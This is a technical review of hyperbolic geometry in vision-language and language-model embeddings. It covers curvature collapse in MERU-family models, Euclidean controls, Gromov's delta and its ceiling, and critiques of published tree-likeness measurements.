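A vision-language model has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, trains the two together so that an image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its caption's. The model can then classify a photo without further training (zero-shot classification) by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of an owl". CLIP scales every vector to length 1, so only the direction carries information.

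Desai, Nickel and colleagues (2023) observe in *Hyperbolic Image-Text Representations* that a caption is usually more general than the image it describes. "A dog" fits many photos, and each photo contains details that the caption omits. Their model, MERU, keeps CLIP's flat networks and adds an exponential map at the end. Training combines two losses. The contrastive loss has the same form as Nickel and Kiela's and makes each image closer in Lorentz distance to its own caption than to other captions. The entailment loss penalizes an image that lies outside its caption's entailment cone.

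Desai and colleagues trained MERU and comparable CLIP models on 12 million image-caption pairs. The largest MERU classified 38.8% of ImageNet photos correctly, against 38.4% for CLIP, while the medium-sized MERU scored 37.5% against 37.9%. MERU's retrieval scores were mostly about a point higher. Its advantage on ImageNet was larger when the vectors had only 64 dimensions, at 32.3% against 30.2%. Captions lay nearer the origin than images, as intended. In one example, the path from a photo of a horse to the origin passed the captions "white horse", "equine", "equestrian", "beauty", "female" and "fluffy", which look like a taxonomy only for the first few steps before becoming vague.

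CLIP is a poor control for curvature because its vectors all have the same length. MERU differs from it in curvature, but also in letting vector length vary and in using an entailment loss. When Desai and colleagues dropped the entailment loss, retrieval improved slightly. They call the effect mostly inconsequential, although the largest model's ImageNet score fell from 38.8% to 33.8%.

HyCoCLIP, the model in *Compositional Entailment Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2024), also learns from parts of images and captions. It treats a crop showing only a dog as more general than the full image, and the phrase "a dog" as more general than the full caption. Each training example provides four cone relations: caption to image, phrase to crop, crop to image and phrase to caption. The paper reports better zero-shot classification than CLIP and MERU, but states that the method may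 not suit large-scale retrieval.

HyCoCLIP scored 43.1% on ImageNet, against 36.9% for CLIP and 36.2% for MERU, in a comparison of medium-sized models by Huynh, Souri and colleagues (2026) in *ARGENT*. MERU has the same geometry as HyCoCLIP but did no better than CLIP, so HyCoCLIP's gain more likely comes from the crops and phrases it trains on. But when Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models*, gave a small CLIP the crops and phrases as extra training pairs, its score barely changed (32.5% against 32.7%). This suggests that HyCoCLIP's losses, which relate parts to wholes, also matter.

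PHyCLIP splits HyCoCLIP's 512 dimensions into 64 hyperbolic spaces of 8 dimensions, each with its own learned curvature. It scores a pair of embeddings by the average of their 64 distances, so that different spaces can hold different hierarchies and a scene's embedding can combine them. Luo and colleagues report an ImageNet score of 37.1% for a small PHyCLIP model, against 36.4% for HyCoCLIP.

### Flat models with the same losses

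A fairer control lets Euclidean vectors have any length and trains them with the same kinds of loss as hyperbolic models. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) introduced such a model, EuCLIP, which measures similarity by Euclidean distance. It matched or exceeded CLIP's performance and represented hierarchical relations at least as well as MERU.

Byrman and colleagues extended the comparison to the later models, training MERU, HyCoCLIP, PHyCLIP and ARGENT (a 2026 successor to HyCoCLIP) in two sizes each on three million image-caption pairs. For each of these eight models, they also trained a Euclidean version with the same data, losses and settings, replacing the hyperbolic formulas with Euclidean ones. The Euclidean version had a better classification average for six of the eight models and a better retrieval average for seven. On five measures of how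 far wrong answers lie from the right ones in WordNet, the Euclidean versions did better in 30 of the 40 comparisons and the hyperbolic models in nine, with one tie.

The results show that hyperbolic geometry wasn't needed, but not that flat space is better, because the differences are small and each model was trained only once. Captions, phrases, crops and images lie at almost the same distances from the origin in the flat-space twins as in the hyperbolic models. The radial arrangement therefore comes from the losses, which work in either space.

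In a second test, Byrman and colleagues took the trained hyperbolic models, skipped the exponential map and compared the flat vectors directly. Average classification scores changed by at most 0.09 percentage points and average retrieval scores by at most 0.23. Skipping the map made equally little difference in the released versions of MERU and HyCoCLIP, whose training sets were much larger.

### How far out the points lie

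Kim and colleagues had meanwhile measured where these models' embeddings lie. They audited seven released models from the MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP families and trained further versions from scratch on 13.1 million pairs. Their main measure is the dimensionless radius u. The last column of the table below shows how much longer a circle through the outermost image is than a flat circle of the same radius.

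| Released models | Average u, by type of input | Largest u of any image | Excess length of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERU | 0.17 to 0.28 | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| HyCoCLIP | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.7% |
| PHyCLIP | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.37 | 2.2% |

No point comes near u = 0.84, where the excess reaches 10%. Curvature has little effect at these distances. For two children at right angles from their parent, the direct route between them at u = 0.37 is 0.715 of the route through the parent, compared with 0.707 in flat space and 1 in a tree. Limited numerical precision can't explain the small radii, because MERU computes its exponential map and losses in 32-bit numbers, which allow a radius of about 9 in the Lorentz model, and these points are all within 0.4.

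The lower limit on c isn't limiting the models' performance either. When Kim and colleagues reduced the limit from 0.1 to 0.001, c fell further. In the medium-sized HyCoCLIP it fell to 0.009, about a tenth of its former value, but the vectors grew about three times as long, so u hardly changed (0.202 before, 0.195 after). In MERU the vectors grew less, and u dropped from 0.30 to 0.18. Some performance scores rose and others fell, mostly by less than a percentage point, and HyCoCLIP became slightly better at retrieval.

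### How low curvature satisfies the entailment loss

The entailment loss was supposed to organise the hierarchy, but it can also be reduced by flattening the space. Written in terms of u, the formula of Ganea and colleagues for a cone's half-aperture ψ is

sin ψ = 2K / (√c · ρ) = 0.2 / u,

with K = 0.1 and ρ the length of the point's spatial part. The half-aperture reaches 90 degrees at u = 0.2, and closer to the origin, where the formula defines no cone, the code keeps it at 90.

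For a caption with ρ = 1, the cone's half-aperture is 11.5 degrees at c = 1. An image 60 degrees off the cone's axis is then 48.5 degrees outside the cone, and the loss is large. At c = 0.1 the half-aperture is 39 degrees, so the same image is only 21 degrees outside. At c = 0.04 the half-aperture is 90 degrees and the loss is zero. The model can therefore eliminate the loss by lowering c, without changing the angle or learning anything about captions and images. Kim and colleagues call this the low-curvature shortcut.

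The cones around captions were fully open in every family, so their width no longer depended on how general the caption was. A fully open cone, at 90 degrees, is a half-space, which still excludes some images. To fall inside it, an image has to lie further out than its caption in roughly the caption's direction. In most of the models, true pairs met this condition far more often than random ones. But in two of the comparisons on models retrained with the lower limit on c, every random pair also met it, so the cones excluded nothing.

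To see which loss lowers the curvature, Kim and colleagues measured how much each loss contributed to the gradient of c during six training runs. While c was falling from 1 to 0.1, the entailment loss pushed it down at every step, and the contrastive loss mostly pushed it up. In the typical step of a run, the entailment loss's push was between 10 and 140 times as strong, even after accounting for its smaller weight in the total loss.

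Curvature also collapsed in runs without any entailment loss, so the shortcut isn't the whole explanation. In those runs, curvature reached its limit after about 10,000 steps instead of 7,400. u first rose to about 1.6, where curvature is noticeable, then shrank steadily, ending near 0.1 in the two runs that Kim and colleagues continued to 40,000 steps. Once c reached its limit, u fell further only because the vectors got shorter. Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero, may be responsible, but the experiments didn't test this.

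Fixing c in advance doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Desai and colleagues held it at 1, the medium-sized MERU trained normally and scored 37.9% on ImageNet, but the largest failed and scored 0.7%. A fixed c also doesn't stop the vectors from shrinking.

The values of u for the crops, whose cones should contain the full images, also fit the shortcut. In HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP with the lower limit on c, they end up between 0.187 and 0.196. This is just below 0.2, where the cones become fully open and widening them further brings no benefit. However, all three families use K = 0.1, so nobody has yet checked whether u ends up elsewhere when K changes.

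### Is there any radial order?

Specific concepts can lie further from the origin than general ones even in a nearly flat space. Kim and colleagues looked for this order in CIFAR-100, an image dataset whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 broader ones. They counted how often a class lay further out than its broader class, and compared this rate with the rates after randomly re-pairing classes with broader classes, because a difference in the length of the text prompts, for example, could push all the specific classes outwards.

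None of the released models had a detectably higher rate for true pairs than for random ones. The largest gap was about 5 percentage points, with the higher rate for random pairs. Some retrained models did have a detectably higher rate for true pairs, by up to 9.5 points, but no such result appeared in all three training runs of a medium-sized model.

In simulations with a planted signal, this test detected an excess of 13.5 points in 80% of trials, so it could easily have missed a weaker order. It also cannot detect a hierarchy in which all broad classes lie at one radius and all specific classes at a larger one, because random pairs would then be ordered as well as true pairs. The raw rates are evidence against such an arrangement here, since in the released medium-sized models between 35% and 61% of classes lay further out than their broader class, compared with 50% expected by chance.

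More sensitive tests did find traces of order. Full captions tend to lie further from the origin than phrases taken from them, and the tendency is stronger than in random pairings. HyCoCLIP's loss rewards this order, but MERU shows it too without training on phrases. In CLIP without its length normalisation, the order is reversed. However, once the angles are known, the radius explains at most 0.23% more of the variation in whether a phrase and a caption belong together.

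Kim and colleagues also moved from specific WordNet concepts towards the origin and checked which concepts lay nearest along the way. When the only candidates were a concept's own ancestors, they appeared in partly the right order. When every concept in the hierarchy was a candidate, none of the four models tested reached the threshold for a usable hierarchy. The same few concepts could make up between 86% and 99% of those retrieved from outside the correct branch.

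 Such concepts, known as hubs, lie close to many unrelated paths and so crowd out the true ancestors.

The models encode part of the taxonomy, mostly in the directions of their vectors. Across pairs of CIFAR-100 classes, the correlation between angle-based distance and WordNet distance was 0.49 for MERU and 0.37 for CLIP. Adding the difference in radius barely improved the prediction. The highest correlation, 0.51, came from the retrained HyCoCLIP whose curvature had fallen to 0.009. In another test, Kim and colleagues used the models to search for photos matching broad categories. HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP scored 0.33 to 0.34 in average precision, while MERU and the flat CLIP both scored 0.18 to 0.19. The higher scores went with the use of crops and phrases rather than hyperbolic space, which MERU also uses.

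The audit covers three model families with similar training recipes, so other losses or data might make better use of curvature. Kim and colleagues ask future papers to report the distribution of u, the share of fully open cones, cone violations in both directions, radial order compared with random pairs, and what radius adds to angle.

### Attempted remedies

Huynh and colleagues independently identified a related weakness, which they call cone collapse. A model can also widen a cone by moving the general concept towards the origin. ARGENT removes the cone's width from the loss and penalises the angle itself, so widening the cone no longer lowers the loss. The penalty for a crop and its full image is weaker when the two are nearly identical. Another term, ρ² − log ρ, keeps vectors from becoming too short or too long.

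ARGENT improved on HyCoCLIP's ImageNet score by 0.9 to 1.7 points, depending on model size. On a new test of whether captions at several levels of detail entail an image, ARGENT's small model scored 99.3, HyCoCLIP's 96.8 and MERU's 58.4, where 50 is chance. The test scores pairs by the same angle that ARGENT's loss minimises, which gives ARGENT an advantage.

None of this makes the space more curved. The term ρ² − log ρ is smallest at ρ = 0.71, which corresponds to u = 0.22 when c = 0.1, about where the older models already were. Byrman and colleagues reimplemented ARGENT because no public code existed. They found that its curvature also fell to its lower limit and that a flat version of the model performed about as well.

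Luo and colleagues address a conflict between the two losses. The contrastive loss pulls an image and its caption together, including in radius, while the entailment loss needs them at different radii. Their model, AURORA, matches images and captions by angle alone and leaves the radius free for the hierarchy. A concept q counts as a kind of p if

√c · (‖z_q‖ − ‖z_p‖) ≥ θ / β,

where z is the flat vector before the exponential map, θ is the angle between the two vectors in radians and β is 8. An image 60 degrees away from its caption must then lie at least 0.13 further out, in units of 1/√c. Unlike the older cones, these do not widen as the general concept approaches the origin. AURORA also trains on mismatched pairs, which should violate the rule.

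A small AURORA model scored 41.5% on ImageNet, compared with 37.6% for ARGENT. It scored 40.3% without any entailment loss and 38.1% with conventional cones, so the cones made classification worse. But AURORA's matching score and new rule both use only the lengths and angles of flat vectors. Curvature only rescales β, and the rule would be just as transitive in flat space. AURORA's gains are therefore better evidence for separating angle from radius than for hyperbolic geometry.

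A loss on u could also reward greater depth directly. Kim and colleagues object that a model could reduce this loss by lengthening its vectors instead of raising c. But their measure depends only on the product √c · ρ, so longer vectors would also make the geometry more hyperbolic. The practical difficulty is keeping the lengths from growing without limit.

### Language models

Researchers have added hyperbolic geometry to language models after training, during fine-tuning and from the start of training. The Euclidean controls in these studies generally match the hyperbolic models less closely than those of Byrman and colleagues do.

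*Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Hierarchy Transformers, which are sentence encoders retrained on a taxonomy. The method treats an encoder's d-dimensional output as a point in a cube enclosed by a Poincaré ball of radius √d. One loss pulls a concept towards its hypernym and away from unrelated concepts, and another places the hypernym nearer the centre than the concept. Because the encoder takes names as input, it can also embed concepts that were not in the training taxonomy.

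The tests measure whether the encoder can infer indirect hypernyms after training on direct ones, and whether it can predict missing "is a kind of" links. The retrained encoders did better than both the original encoders and encoders with standard fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning differs in its loss as well as its geometry, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of curvature. With a ball of this size, u exceeds 1 only if the typical size of the coordinates is above 0.41, where 1 is the face of the cube, so measuring that size would be a simple first check.

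HypLoRA, from *Hyperbolic Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), modifies LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a large model with limited computing resources. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to a layer's output. HypLoRA maps the hidden state onto the hyperboloid, applies the correction there and maps the result back. Its reported gains over LoRA were first on arithmetic problems and later also on commonsense questions.

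Ordinary LoRA is a natural baseline, but comparing HypLoRA with it doesn't show whether curvature caused the gains. The exponential and logarithmic maps change only the length of a vector, so much of what HypLoRA adds is a correction whose size depends on the length of the hidden state differently than in ordinary LoRA. Testing a flat adapter with similar rescaling would separate the effect of curvature from that of rescaling, much as RotL did for the knowledge-graph model RotH.

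HELM (He, Anand and colleagues, 2025) is a family of language models with up to about a billion parameters, trained from scratch with hyperbolic operations throughout. Its larger versions send each token to several subnetworks, called experts, that work in spaces of different curvature. The controls are flat models of similar size that use the LLaMA and DeepSeek designs and were trained on the same text. This is the closest of the four to a proper comparison, and HELM gained up to 4% on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. Models this small, trained on only a few billion tokens, score close to guessing on such tests, so a gain of a few points is weak evidence. The hyperbolic and flat models also differ in many operations, any of which could account for the gain.

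*Hierarchical Mamba Meets Hyperbolic Geometry* (Patil, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to Mamba, an architecture that reads text with a running summary instead of attention. The model projects Mamba's output into the Poincaré ball or onto the hyperboloid, with a learned curvature, and is trained with hyperbolic losses on taxonomies such as WordNet. It did better than Euclidean baselines at inferring indirect hypernyms and predicting missing links. As with Hierarchy Transformers, the model differs from its baselines partly in its losses. Testing a Euclidean version with matching losses and measuring u would show whether the learned curvature has any effect.

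## How is the tree-likeness of a set of distances measured?

The dimensionless radius u shows how strongly a model uses its hyperbolic coordinates, but almost no networks have such coordinates. For ordinary vectors, researchers measure how closely the distances between them resemble distances in a tree, usually with Gromov's δ, or delta-hyperbolicity. Computing δ requires only the distances between points, so researchers can use it on a graph, a set of images or the hidden states of a language model.

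### The four-point rule

There are three ways to split four points into two pairs. For each split, add the distance within one pair to the distance within the other. Take owl, parrot, dog and cat in the small tree where bird and mammal are both directly under animal:

- owl–parrot plus dog–cat is 2 + 2 = 4
- owl–dog plus parrot–cat is 4 + 4 = 8
- owl–cat plus parrot–dog is 4 + 4 = 8

The two largest sums are equal. Both count the path between bird and mammal twice, and the smallest sum leaves it out. This equality holds for any four points of any tree.

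Conversely, if the two largest sums are equal for every four points, some tree with suitable link lengths reproduces all the distances. *Phylogenetics beyond biology* credits this theorem to Buneman and three other mathematicians, and biologists rely on it when they reconstruct evolutionary trees from the distances between species. The tree may need branching points that are not in the data, such as animal, bird and mammal in this example.

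In 1987 Mikhail Gromov turned the rule into a measure. The δ of four points is half the gap between the two largest sums, and the δ of a set is the largest δ of any four of its points. For the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the sums are 2, 2 and 2√2, so δ is √2 − 1, about 0.414. Doubling the sides doubles δ, so the flat plane has no finite δ. In the hyperbolic plane, δ never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, however far apart the points are.

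Katsman and Gilbert object that every tree has a δ of 0, regardless of how much it branches. For example, δ is 0 both for a chain with no branches and for a star with a thousand leaves and no intermediate levels.

### Gromov products, cost and sampling

Most programs use an equivalent definition. Choose a base point w and compute, for every two points x and y, the Gromov product

(x|y)_w = ½( d(x, w) + d(y, w) − d(x, y) ).

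In a tree, this is the length of path that the routes from w to x and from w to y have in common. Starting from animal, the routes to owl and parrot share one link, and the product is ½(2 + 2 − 2) = 1. The routes to owl and dog share nothing, and the product is 0. δ is then the smallest number for which

(x|z)_w ≥ min{ (x|y)_w , (y|z)_w } − δ

holds for all x, y, z and w. In a tree it holds with δ = 0: if owl's route overlaps with parrot's for one link, and parrot's with robin's for one link, then owl's overlaps with robin's for at least one link.

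Computing δ exactly is slow for large sets. A thousand points have 41 billion quadruples, and WordNet's nouns have about 2 × 10¹⁸. *Bridging Arbitrary and Tree Metrics via Differentiable Gromov Hyperbolicity* (Houedry, Martin-Baillon and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the best known exact algorithm takes on the order of n^3.69 steps for n points. A common shortcut is to check only the quadruples that include one fixed base point. This can miss the worst quadruple, but Chatterjee and Sloman (2019) note in *Average Gromov Hyperbolicity and the Parisi Ansatz* that the true δ is at most twice the result.

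Another shortcut is to sample quadruples at random. Because δ is a maximum, a sample can only underestimate it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, draw 2,000 quadruples per prompt and layer, while a prompt of 100 tokens has 3.9 million. If one quadruple in 10,000 comes near the maximum, a sample of 2,000 misses all of them 82% of the time. Houedry and colleagues describe a worse case, a large tree with four extra points attached far from the rest. Those four points may determine δ, but a small sample will almost never include all four. Larger samples tend to give a higher δ, so comparisons between data sets should use samples of equal size.

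### Relative delta and its ceiling

Since δ grows with the scale of the distances, researchers divide it by the largest distance in the set, D. Relative delta, as defined here, is 2δ/D. Yang and colleagues use δ/D without the factor of 2, so their numbers have to be doubled before any comparison. The two conventions give:

| Four points | δ | δ/D | 2δ/D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any four nodes of a tree | 0 | 0 | 0 |
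| Flat square, side 1 | 0.414 | 0.293 | 0.586 |
| Same square, city-block distance | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Four evenly spaced points on a globe's equator, radius 1 | 1.571 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic square, diagonal 1 | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.558 |
| Hyperbolic square, diagonal 10 | 0.693 | 0.069 | 0.139 |

The hyperbolic rows follow from a formula in *Characterizing Hyperbolicity in Graphs* (Quraishi, 2026). If the largest distance among four points in the hyperbolic plane is x, the largest possible δ is x − arcosh(cosh²(x/2)). A small hyperbolic square scores almost the same as a flat one, because hyperbolic space is nearly flat at small scales.

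The triangle inequality limits relative delta to 1 for any set of distances. For Euclidean distances the limit is much lower, and Ptolemy's inequality supplies most of the proof. Let p and q be the two distances in the largest sum, with p at least as large as q, and let M be the middle sum. By Ptolemy's inequality, pq is at most the product of the two distances in the middle sum plus the product of the two in the smallest. A product of two numbers is at most a quarter of the square of their sum, so

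pq ≤ M²/4 + M²/4 = M²/2, and therefore M ≥ √(2pq).

Ptolemy's inequality is not enough when q is small, but the triangle inequality also gives M ≥ p. The gap between the two largest sums, p + q − M, is therefore at most q and at most p + q − √(2pq). If q is less than half of p, the gap is less than p/2. Otherwise the second bound increases with q, and at q = p it reaches (2 − √2)p. Since p is at most D, relative delta is at most

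2 − √2 ≈ 0.586

in any number of dimensions, and the square attains it. Without the factor of 2 the ceiling is 0.293, a constant that Quraishi proved for the Euclidean and hyperbolic planes after earlier work had found it numerically. The ceiling is also a useful check on published numbers, since some of the values that Yang and colleagues report for language models are above it.

### The image-network measurements

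Relative delta became popular in machine learning through Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings*. They took three image networks trained on ImageNet, fed them photos from four datasets, and measured Euclidean distances between the resulting feature vectors. Each score is an average over ten samples of 1,000 images:

| Photos | Inception v3 | ResNet34 | VGG19 |
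|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| MiniImageNet | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The numbers themselves are sound. *Manify* (2025), a paper on a software library for curved spaces, repeats the measurements on the two CIFAR datasets and gets 0.21 to 0.27.

The interpretation of the scores is weaker. Khrulkov and colleagues concluded that image data are strongly hyperbolic because the scores are much closer to 0 than to 1. For calibration they measured a random tree (0.0), points in the Poincaré disc (0.18), a hemisphere (0.86) and a sphere (0.97), but they did not measure a flat space. Euclidean distances cannot score above 0.586, so 1 is the wrong upper reference point. *Lorentz Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) also takes values closer to 0 than to 1 as a sign of strong latent hyperbolicity, and describes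 text embeddings that average about 0.3 as tree-like.

Khrulkov and colleagues also proposed choosing a model's curvature from the score, with c = (0.144/relative delta)². The 0.144 comes from 2 × 0.88/12.2, which has two errors. They treat 12.2 as the diameter of the usable part of the Poincaré ball, but it is the radius. They also use 0.88, which comes from a definition of δ based on triangles, when the four-point definition gives 0.69. Correcting both changes the constant to 0.057, so a relative delta of 0.25 gives c = 0.05 instead of 0.33. They mention that 0.05 sometimes worked better. The corrected formula still assumes that the embedding will have a fixed width, which training doesn't guarantee.

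### Low scores without a hierarchy

Distances between random points in many dimensions look tree-like. If each of d coordinates comes from a standard normal distribution, the distance between two points is close to √(2d), with a standard deviation of only about 1 whatever the dimension. In 512 dimensions, nearly all distances lie between 29 and 35. If they were all exactly 32, they would fit a star, a tree in which a link of length 16 joins each point to one central node. A star has a δ of 0 even though it has no levels of generality.

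A rough calculation for 1,000 such random points, using one base point as in the image measurements, gives a relative delta of about 0.19 in 512 dimensions, 0.10 in 2,048 and 0.05 in 8,192. ResNet34's final features have 512 coordinates and scored 0.21 to 0.26, so by this measure they are no more tree-like than noise. The comparison slightly favors the random points, because real features vary mostly along fewer directions, which raises their score. A better null model would draw random points with the same spread as the features in every direction.

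Researchers have published versions of this null model. Gilbert and Yim (2024), in *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average*, use Gaussian points in many dimensions to study how flat data might appear almost hyperbolic. *Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings* (2025) reports simulations with Gaussian samples in spaces of several curvatures, including spheres, where both the largest and the average δ fell as the dimension rose. The paper suggests that higher-dimensional data may be more hyperbolic, but the samples had no hierarchy, so it is safer to conclude that scores from different dimensions are not comparable.

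A single outlier also lowers the relative delta, because it increases D. The corners of a unit square have a relative delta of 0.586. Adding a fifth point on the extension of one side, 10 units from that side's far corner, leaves δ at 0.414 but lowers the relative delta to 0.08.

Tight clusters have a similar effect. The δ of four points is never larger than the smallest distance among them. If the data form only three clusters, any four points include two from the same cluster, so when each cluster is a twentieth as wide as the whole set, relative delta is at most 0.1. Data with more clusters can also score low if the clusters are about equally far apart, which again gives a star. A low score therefore doesn't show that clusters nest inside larger ones.

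Projecting embeddings into hyperbolic space before measuring their distances may also affect the score. *A Hyperbolic Perspective on Hierarchical Structure in Object-Centric Scene Representations* (2026) finds that the score fell as the target space became more curved, and acknowledges that this trend may partly reflect the target space rather than the embeddings.

A low relative delta doesn't prove that there is a hierarchy, and it isn't necessary for encoding one either. In the flat encoding with perpendicular links, squared distances match a tree exactly, but δ uses the plain distances. A chain of nine links therefore has a relative delta of at least 0.16, even though the hierarchy can be fully recovered.

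### From a small delta to an actual tree

The main theoretical reason to care about δ is a theorem of Gromov's. Houedry and colleagues state it as follows. For n points and any base point w, there is a tree that keeps every distance to w exactly, makes no other distance longer, and shortens none by more than

2δ log₂(n − 2).

To set how much of their route from w two points x and y should share, the construction takes every chain of points from x to y, scores it by the smallest Gromov product between neighbours, and uses the highest score. If δ is 0, this equals the original product. Otherwise, the four-point rule allows an error of up to δ each time two chains are joined. Repeatedly halving a chain of up to n points takes about log₂ n rounds, which gives the logarithm in the error bound. Chatterjee and Sloman note that an error of order δ log n is the best possible.

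The error is at most relative delta × log₂(n − 2) × D. With 1,000 points and a relative delta of 0.25, this bound is about 2.5 times the largest distance in the data, so the theorem guarantees nothing. To guarantee errors below a tenth of the largest distance, relative delta would have to be about 0.01. Real data may fit a tree much better than the bound suggests, but finding out requires building the tree and measuring the error.

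### Average delta

The maximum can also exaggerate how far a set is from a tree. If all but four of 1,000 points fit a tree, only one quadruple in 41 billion contains all four exceptions, but it may determine δ for the whole set. *On the Hyperbolicity of Small-World and Tree-Like Random Graphs* (2012), which studies trees with random rewiring, calls for a measure more robust to noise. Tifrea and colleagues used the average δ over quadruples for this reason. *Metric tree-like structures in real-life networks* (2014) reports the share of quadruples with each value of δ, which is more informative than the maximum or the average alone.

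Chatterjee and Sloman proved that if the average δ is small enough, there is a tree that matches the Gromov products with a small average error. The bound does not depend on the number of points, which is an improvement for large data sets. However, the proof relies on Szemerédi's regularity lemma, a tool from graph theory that gives extremely weak estimates, so nobody can say how small the average δ must be for a given accuracy.

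The average δ is also more likely to be misleadingly low when distances are nearly equal. For 1,000 Gaussian points in 512 dimensions, twice the average δ is about 0.02 of the largest distance, roughly a tenth of the score based on the maximum. Gilbert and Yim found a similar effect in random graphs where every node has the same number of links, at least three. As these graphs grow, the maximum δ increases like log n, while the average stays almost constant. Yet their triangles are fat on average, whereas triangles in a tree collapse to three-legged stars. Comparison with a null model is therefore even more important for the average δ than for the maximum.

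### A version that can be trained

Gradient descent works poorly with δ, because the maximum depends on a single quadruple at a time. Houedry and colleagues replace each maximum by the smooth function

(1/λ) log( e^(λx₁) + e^(λx₂) + … ),

and each minimum by the same function with −λ. For the values 1, 2 and 3, the smooth maximum is 3.41 at λ = 1 and 3.000005 at λ = 10. The resulting smooth δ lies between δ − (ln 2)/λ and δ + (4 ln n)/λ. With 32 points and λ = 10, it can be up to 1.4 too high, which is a lot if the distances themselves are only a few units.

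DeltaZero starts from a table of distances and adjusts it to reduce the smooth δ without moving far from the original. It works on random batches of 32 points and repairs any violations of the triangle inequality after each step. Gromov's construction then turns the adjusted distances into a tree. On all seven data sets tested, DeltaZero's trees had a smaller worst error than those of five existing methods. For a network of computer scientists and their doctoral advisers, where the largest distance is 28, the worst error fell from 13.3 with Gromov's construction alone to 10.3. For gene-expression data from mouse brain cells, where the largest distance is 0.87, it fell from 0.43 to 0.24. In both cases, the remaining worst error is still more than a quarter of the largest distance.

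Houedry and colleagues also prove that batches give a good estimate of δ, but their proof assumes that all distances are independent random draws, which rules out any real hierarchy. They suggest using the smooth δ as an extra loss term when training other models. A network could reduce such a loss by shrinking all its distances, or by making its points equally far apart, without learning a hierarchy.

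## Do the representations of ordinary language models have a hyperbolic shape?

Researchers have looked for three signs of hyperbolic geometry in models that compute in flat space: a low relative delta, radial order, and neighbourhoods that grow exponentially, so that the number of tokens within distance r of a given token rises faster than any power of r. A good hyperbolic embedding of a large taxonomy has all three. But flat vectors with no hierarchy can show any of them, so each measurement has to be compared with the same measurement on such vectors. The measurements below use a model's vectors directly, without a trained probe.

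### Relative delta of token embeddings

The best-known measurements come from Menglin Yang, Ram Samarth B B and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, which introduced HypLoRA. They took the token embeddings of all the tokens in a prompt, computed relative delta from the straight-line distances, and averaged over prompts from four collections of arithmetic problems:

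| Model | MAWPS | SVAMP | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

For comparison, they measured a tree (0.00), a citation network (0.40), a random graph (0.62) and a sphere (0.99). They concluded that token embeddings have a strong tree-like structure. Patil and colleagues cite the result in their survey as compelling evidence that hyperbolic geometry suits language models.

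The paper's reference values don't include random points in flat space, which also have a low relative delta when there are many dimensions. These models have between 3,072 and 5,120 coordinates per token. For 100 random points in 4,096 dimensions, equivalent to a 100-token prompt, a rough calculation gives a relative delta of 0.04 if the program samples 1,000 quadruples and 0.06 if it checks every quadruple that includes one base point. The paper mentions both procedures. Every average in the table is at or above that level, so by this measure the embeddings are no more tree-like than random points. As with the image features, a fairer control would give the random points the same spread as the embeddings in each direction.

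Menglin Yang and colleagues tested their method on graphs whose delta they knew. They used a small graph neural network to turn the graphs' nodes into Euclidean vectors, and the delta of the vectors rose with the delta of the graphs. This shows that trees tend to produce vectors with a low delta, but it doesn't rule out that other structures do too.

Relative delta also rises inside the network. In Gemma-7B, it goes from 0.11 on GSM8K and 0.12 on AQuA for the token embeddings to 0.28 and 0.31 in the last hidden layer. If the model were building a hierarchy from the prompt and storing it as tree-like distances, one would expect relative delta to fall.

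### The Hyperbolicity Atlas

A much larger study appeared in September 2026. Zhichao Yang and colleagues, in their *Hyperbolicity Atlas*, measured ten open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families on four datasets: MATH500 (mathematics), HumanEval (programming), WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers). One measurement covers the hidden states of one prompt at one layer, and the study has 818,904 of them. These are the medians for Qwen2.5-7B:

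| Prompts | Token embeddings | Middle layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 |
| HumanEval | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 |
| WinoGrande | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 |

The paper mainly concludes that the middle layers are far from tree-like and the last layers are much closer to a tree. It also reports that specialisation matters more than model size, which has little effect. On HumanEval, for instance, the last-layer median is 0.676 for the base model and 0.438 for a version trained on code.

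None of these numbers can come from the paper's formula, δ/D with Euclidean distances, because its value cannot exceed 0.293. The lowest median in the paper's tables is 0.310, and the lower quartile for the same measurement is 0.296. A missing factor of 2 would raise the limit only to 0.586. A different distance measure would not resolve the discrepancy either, because δ/D is at most 0.5 for any distances that satisfy the triangle inequality.

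The program may have subtracted the smallest of the three sums of distances from the largest, when it should have subtracted the second-largest. The ratio could then reach 1. Suppose a prompt contains "the" twice and "of" twice. At the embedding layer, both copies of a word have the same vector, so the three sums are 0, 2d and 2d, where d is the distance between the two words. The correct δ is 0, but this error would give d, which may be nearly as large as D. That would explain why the embedding scores are high for most datasets and low for TruthfulQA, whose short questions rarely repeat words.

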